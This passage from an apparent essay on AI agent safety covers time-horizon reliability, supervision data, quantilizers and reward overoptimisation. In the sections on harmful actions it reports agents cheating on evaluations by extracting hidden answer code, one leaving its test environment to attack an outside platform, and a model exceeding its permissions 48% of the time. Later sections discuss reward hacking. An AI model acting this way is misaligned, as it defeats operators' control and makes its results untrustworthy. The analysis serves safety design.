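Horizons in everyday work may be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI's researchers use agents. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. Part of the gap may come from requests that no agent could have completed, as Naam discusses. Still, Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Operators should base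 time limits on results from their own work where they have them.

### A constant rate of failure

Safety usually requires far fewer failures than one in five. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. This gives:

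success rate = 2^(−t/T)

If an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, its chance of completing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T), where T is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon completes 50% of 10-hour tasks and 25% of 20-hour tasks. The chance that an electronic part is still working follows the same curve if the part fails at random. An agent's success rate would follow it because a long task has many steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the whole task.

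To find the longest task that meets a chosen success rate p, rearrange the formula:

t = T × log₂(1/p)

Since log₂(1/0.99) is 0.0145, an agent with a 10-hour horizon can reach 99% success only on tasks under about 9 minutes. For 99.9% success, the limit is about 52 seconds. Each additional nine in the success rate shortens the limit by a factor of about ten.

Ord found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which is called log-logistic and has one more adjustable number:

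success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/T)^b)

He later changed his mind about the constant rate. In Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who let the failure rate change during a task:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, and typically about 0.6, which means agents fail at a higher rate early in a task than later. One possible reason is that the tests mix easy and hard tasks. The agent fails many of the hard ones early, so the tasks it hasn't failed after an hour are mostly easy.

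The three curves give these limits on task length for a 10-hour horizon. The last column sets b to 1, which matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80% horizon is about a quarter of its 50% horizon.

| Success rate needed | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's type of curve (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 minutes |
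| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 36 seconds |

As with the normal and lognormal curves for the bookshelf, the choice of curve matters most in the tails. The three estimates for 80% success are within a factor of about two, but those for 99.9% differ by a factor of almost 80. GPT-5's results fit a falling rate better than a constant one. Based on its 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a falling rate predicts 21. METR measured 25. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the falling-rate curve, but Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data. In the fits Ord discusses, the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

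The human completion times behind the curves are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times could make every estimated horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but would barely affect the estimated growth rate.

Shortening a task may also help much less at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Cutting tasks from 5 hours to 30 minutes would therefore improve reliability a lot, but cutting them further to 3 minutes would add little.

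Dividing a long job into short pieces doesn't help unless somebody checks them. Under the constant-rate model, an agent with a 10-hour horizon has a 98.9% chance of completing a 10-minute piece, but only a 50% chance of completing sixty in a row, the same as for one 10-hour task. If a reviewer catches and repairs 90% of the failed pieces, the whole job's chance of success rises to 93%.

### Failed tasks and harmful actions

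All these curves predict task failure, not harm. An agent that gives up and reports it is stuck fails the task, and so does one that wipes the disk. A harmful action can also be very short, since deleting a database takes one command.

An agent can score a success by doing something its operator forbade. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

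Unlike a capacitor, an AI agent can act against its own limits. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked an outside platform to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement on that test, but an operator still shouldn't count on an agent to respect a limit it can get around.

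### How users loosen the limits

Microsoft raised Bing Chat's turn limit for everyone at once, whereas Claude Code's users loosen their own limits as they get used to the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Some of the more experienced users may have done so because they disliked the default setting.

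The median unattended run lasts about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so growing trust probably explains part of it.

Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It contrasted runs of about 42 minutes with METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, but acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable. The sevenfold gap is not a true safety margin, because the 42 minutes are the agent's working time, while the five hours are human time on tasks that the model fails half the time. If the agent works four times as fast as a person, a 42-minute run covers 2.8 hours of human work, and its chance of success under the constant-rate model is only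 68%.

Users who keep the prompts may not examine them closely. Notes on the third-party site jc-aiwiki suggest that people approve about 90% of permission prompts, although this is weak evidence for the exact figure. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and two users each approve 90%. A careful user who refuses the worst 100 stops all ten dangerous requests, while a bored user who refuses 100 at random stops about one.

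Anthropic responds to the worry about lax supervision by arguing that experienced users supervise differently. They interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

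This is a reasonable way to supervise programming, where people can test the result before using it, but it is weaker evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. In a wider sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. An agent can also delete a folder before anyone can stop it, whereas a slow robot arm gives a worker time to step back.

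Anthropic advises regulators not to require approval for every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its data on users switching off approval prompts support it. Operators could instead require approval only for irreversible actions. These made up 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's wider sample, so a user would see about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions, few enough to read properly. The agent's software would have to recognise such actions reliably, which Feng and colleagues expect to be difficult. The 0.8% figure is also an estimate made by Claude.

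## Choosing a good action instead of the highest-scoring one

A designer can also limit how hard an agent searches for the best action, which helps even when nobody can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. If people trust some source of ordinary actions, the designer can calculate a proven upper bound on the risk that searching adds.

### Why the top score misleads

Suppose a company's agent drafts 1,000 replies to a complaint and sends the one that a scoring program rates highest. A reply can score well because it is good or because the program overrates it, and the winner has probably benefited from both. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, and everything is measured from its average:

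expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

With equal variances, a reply that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than a typical one.

Picking the top score is the best choice when a higher score always means higher expected quality, but it can backfire when scoring errors get worse at the extremes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a scoring program that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. A thorough search then finds very long answers that score well but are no better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

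### The quantilizer and its bound

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human employee, would take each action. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base's probability, and draws at random from these actions in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it draws from the top 10%. If q is 1, it imitates the base.

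The kept actions have a total probability of q under the base, so the agent divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Now give every action a cost of zero or more, which the score may ignore completely. Adding up over all actions:

expected cost = sum of (new probability × cost) ≤ sum of (base probability × cost) ÷ q

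The last sum is the base's expected cost, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that. If the base does something harmful once in a million choices and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every harmful action scores in the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in a million. An agent that always takes the top-scoring action has no such protection, because if that action is harmful, the agent will take it every time.

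A designer can also calculate q from the level of risk they will tolerate, which nobody could do for Anthropic's sixfold buffer. Taylor proved that no other method gets a higher expected score while keeping to the same bound for every possible harm.

With a language model, it is simpler to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this almost as good as a quantilizer. The same bound applies, with n in place of 1/q, because the chosen answer can't do more harm than all n answers combined, and their combined harm is on average n times the expected harm of a single answer. Picking the best of 100 therefore raises a one-in-a-million risk to at most 1 in 10,000.

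### Harm from many small choices

The bound covers a single choice, and it can become useless when harm builds up over several choices. Suppose a human trader sells heavily in a random 10% of hours, and the market crashes if this happens six hours in a row. The trader has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash in any given six hours. A quantilizer with q of 0.1 imitates the trader but always scores heavy selling highest. Heavy selling then fills the whole top 10%, so the quantilizer sells heavily every hour and is certain to cause a crash.

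In general, if an agent picks the best of n sampled actions at each of m steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to n to the power m times as likely. With n = 10 and m = 6, that is a millionfold increase, which could turn a one-in-a-million risk into a certainty. In this example, picking the best of 10 each hour is a little safer than the quantilizer, because sometimes none of the ten samples is a heavy sale, but the chance of a crash still rises to 7.6%.

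If each harm comes from a single action, the harms add up, and the total stays within n times the base's total. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient algorithm for sequences of decisions, but it relies on a similar assumption that harms are independent. The designer could instead have the agent draw ten complete six-hour plans and choose once, which limits the risk of a crash to 1 in 100,000. The agent then searches far less, because it chooses among ten options once instead of six times.

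### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues measured how much one can search for answers that score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer, before quality drops. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its outputs. They then picked the best of n answers according to a small model and rated it with the large one. As n grew, the large model's rating first rose and then fell.

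They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which shows how far a system's choices have moved from the base. For the best of n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 when n is 100. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as fitted constants, the curve was:

gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

The gain peaks when d is α/2β and disappears at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If quality peaked at the best of 19, the gain would be gone by about the best of 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

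Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better results. A larger language model reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one. The language models were too weak to manipulate the scoring deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar problem in training methods that use no separate reward model, and fitted a closely related curve to the results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that turn images and instructions into actions. Choosing the highest-scoring action from a larger set of candidates increasingly favoured actions that were overrated. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, helped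 only modestly.

### Penalties for leaving the base

Developers often penalize KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they thought the result might depend on their settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty can fail completely when the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are not rare enough. Suppose one answer in a billion has a score at least 1,000 points too high. A model that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1 point without any real improvement. The KL divergence is only about 0.013, because it averages the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become, and the model gives these answers so rarely. A quantilizer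 with q of 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, while this model makes them a million times as likely.

The KL penalty works if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found mostly light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent of quality. A lack of independence may explain why quality fell in the earlier experiments. They also proved that if errors are heavy-tailed, choosing at random among answers that score above a threshold eventually does no better than the base as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's bound on harm still holds in that case, but the agent may gain nothing from its search.

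Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), propose a penalty based on chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages the increase in likelihood itself instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. In the example above it is about 1,000. They apply it to the situations a system gets into as well as its actions. One system in their driving example stops indefinitely on a motorway on-ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do, so the penalty would be large. Their theorem guarantees a minimum improvement:

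true gain ≥ (gain in score − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

Both gains are in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between score and true quality under the base. For a quantilizer, χ² is at most 1/q − 1. If r is 0.8 and scores are normally distributed, drawing from the top 30% guarantees an improvement of about 0.3 standard deviations, but drawing from the top 10% guarantees none. The guarantee is conservative, since with ordinary independent errors the top 10% would be about 1.4 standard deviations better. Using it also requires measuring r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives a penalty strength proportional to √(1 − r²), so the penalty should double if r falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

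### Where to stop

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons between answers in the training data. For best-of-n selection, this means n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

They tested part of the theory with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again with a larger model as the judge, and values of n up to 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If every comparison were relevant to every question, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the theoretical limit on the gain by only about 40%.

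This rule shows how to adjust a limit as the data grows, but a developer still has to find the first limit by experiment. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the best stopping point the hacking threshold. It shows that, under its assumptions, true quality has a single peak, so a developer can find the threshold by adjusting the strength of selection. This search requires trustworthy ratings of true quality, which the developer usually lacks.

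A better scoring method can also change the n at which performance peaks. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school maths problems rose and then fell as n grew, but it kept rising when the researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers.

These are peaks in average quality, so none of them is a safety limit. A disastrous answer that comes up once in a million times barely changes the average, so quality could still be rising when the risk of disaster is already unacceptable. The quantilizer's bound covers such rare answers, provided the base is safe.

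### Whether the base is safe

If the base does harm once in 1,000 choices instead of once in a million, a quantilizer with q of 0.01 may do harm as often as once in 10. If the base does harm once in 100, the bound on the quantilizer's harm rate is 1, which offers no protection. Confirming that the base's rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without harm, by the same calculation as for context limits.

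*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but leaves open where a trusted set of actions to pick from would come from. The usual suggestion is human behaviour. A language model trained on human writing is a convenient way to imitate that behaviour, but the writing includes fiction and criminals' advice, so the model may do things that no sensible employee would.

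The bound also assumes that the score leaves out only costs. Suppose employees sometimes damage records and sometimes repair them, and the score ignores both. The two roughly cancel out under the base distribution, but a quantilizer could keep the damage and drop the repairs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

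Carey also compared the methods in three simple games, giving each agent a flawed score. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised its score leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximising agents in all three games. But only one quantilizer, in the hopping game with q of 0.01, did substantially better than imitating human players. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

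### What the agent gives up

A smaller q gives a higher score but allows more hidden harm. The table assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and a base whose hidden harm averages 0.01 in the same units. The guaranteed value is the average score minus the largest possible hidden harm, the same calculation as in *When to use quantilization*.

| q | Average score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed value |
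|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

Raising q from 0.001 to 0.03 lowers the score by about a third and cuts the largest hidden harm by a factor of 30. That looks like a good trade for routine work such as answering complaints.

The loss is much greater when the base would almost never produce the best solution. If a human chemist would think of a certain drug once in a billion attempts, an agent that picks the best of 100 has at most a one-in-10-million chance of finding it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says limited optimisation would probably reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. It also discusses training an agent only on short-term results, using approval in place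 of long-term ones, which could prevent harmful plans that take many steps.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more optimistic about limits. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed measure of outcomes, such as the number of power cuts on an electricity grid, causes a catastrophe, while an agent that acts at random is safe but useless. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. For a real power grid, someone would still have to find the right limit before the agent exceeded it.
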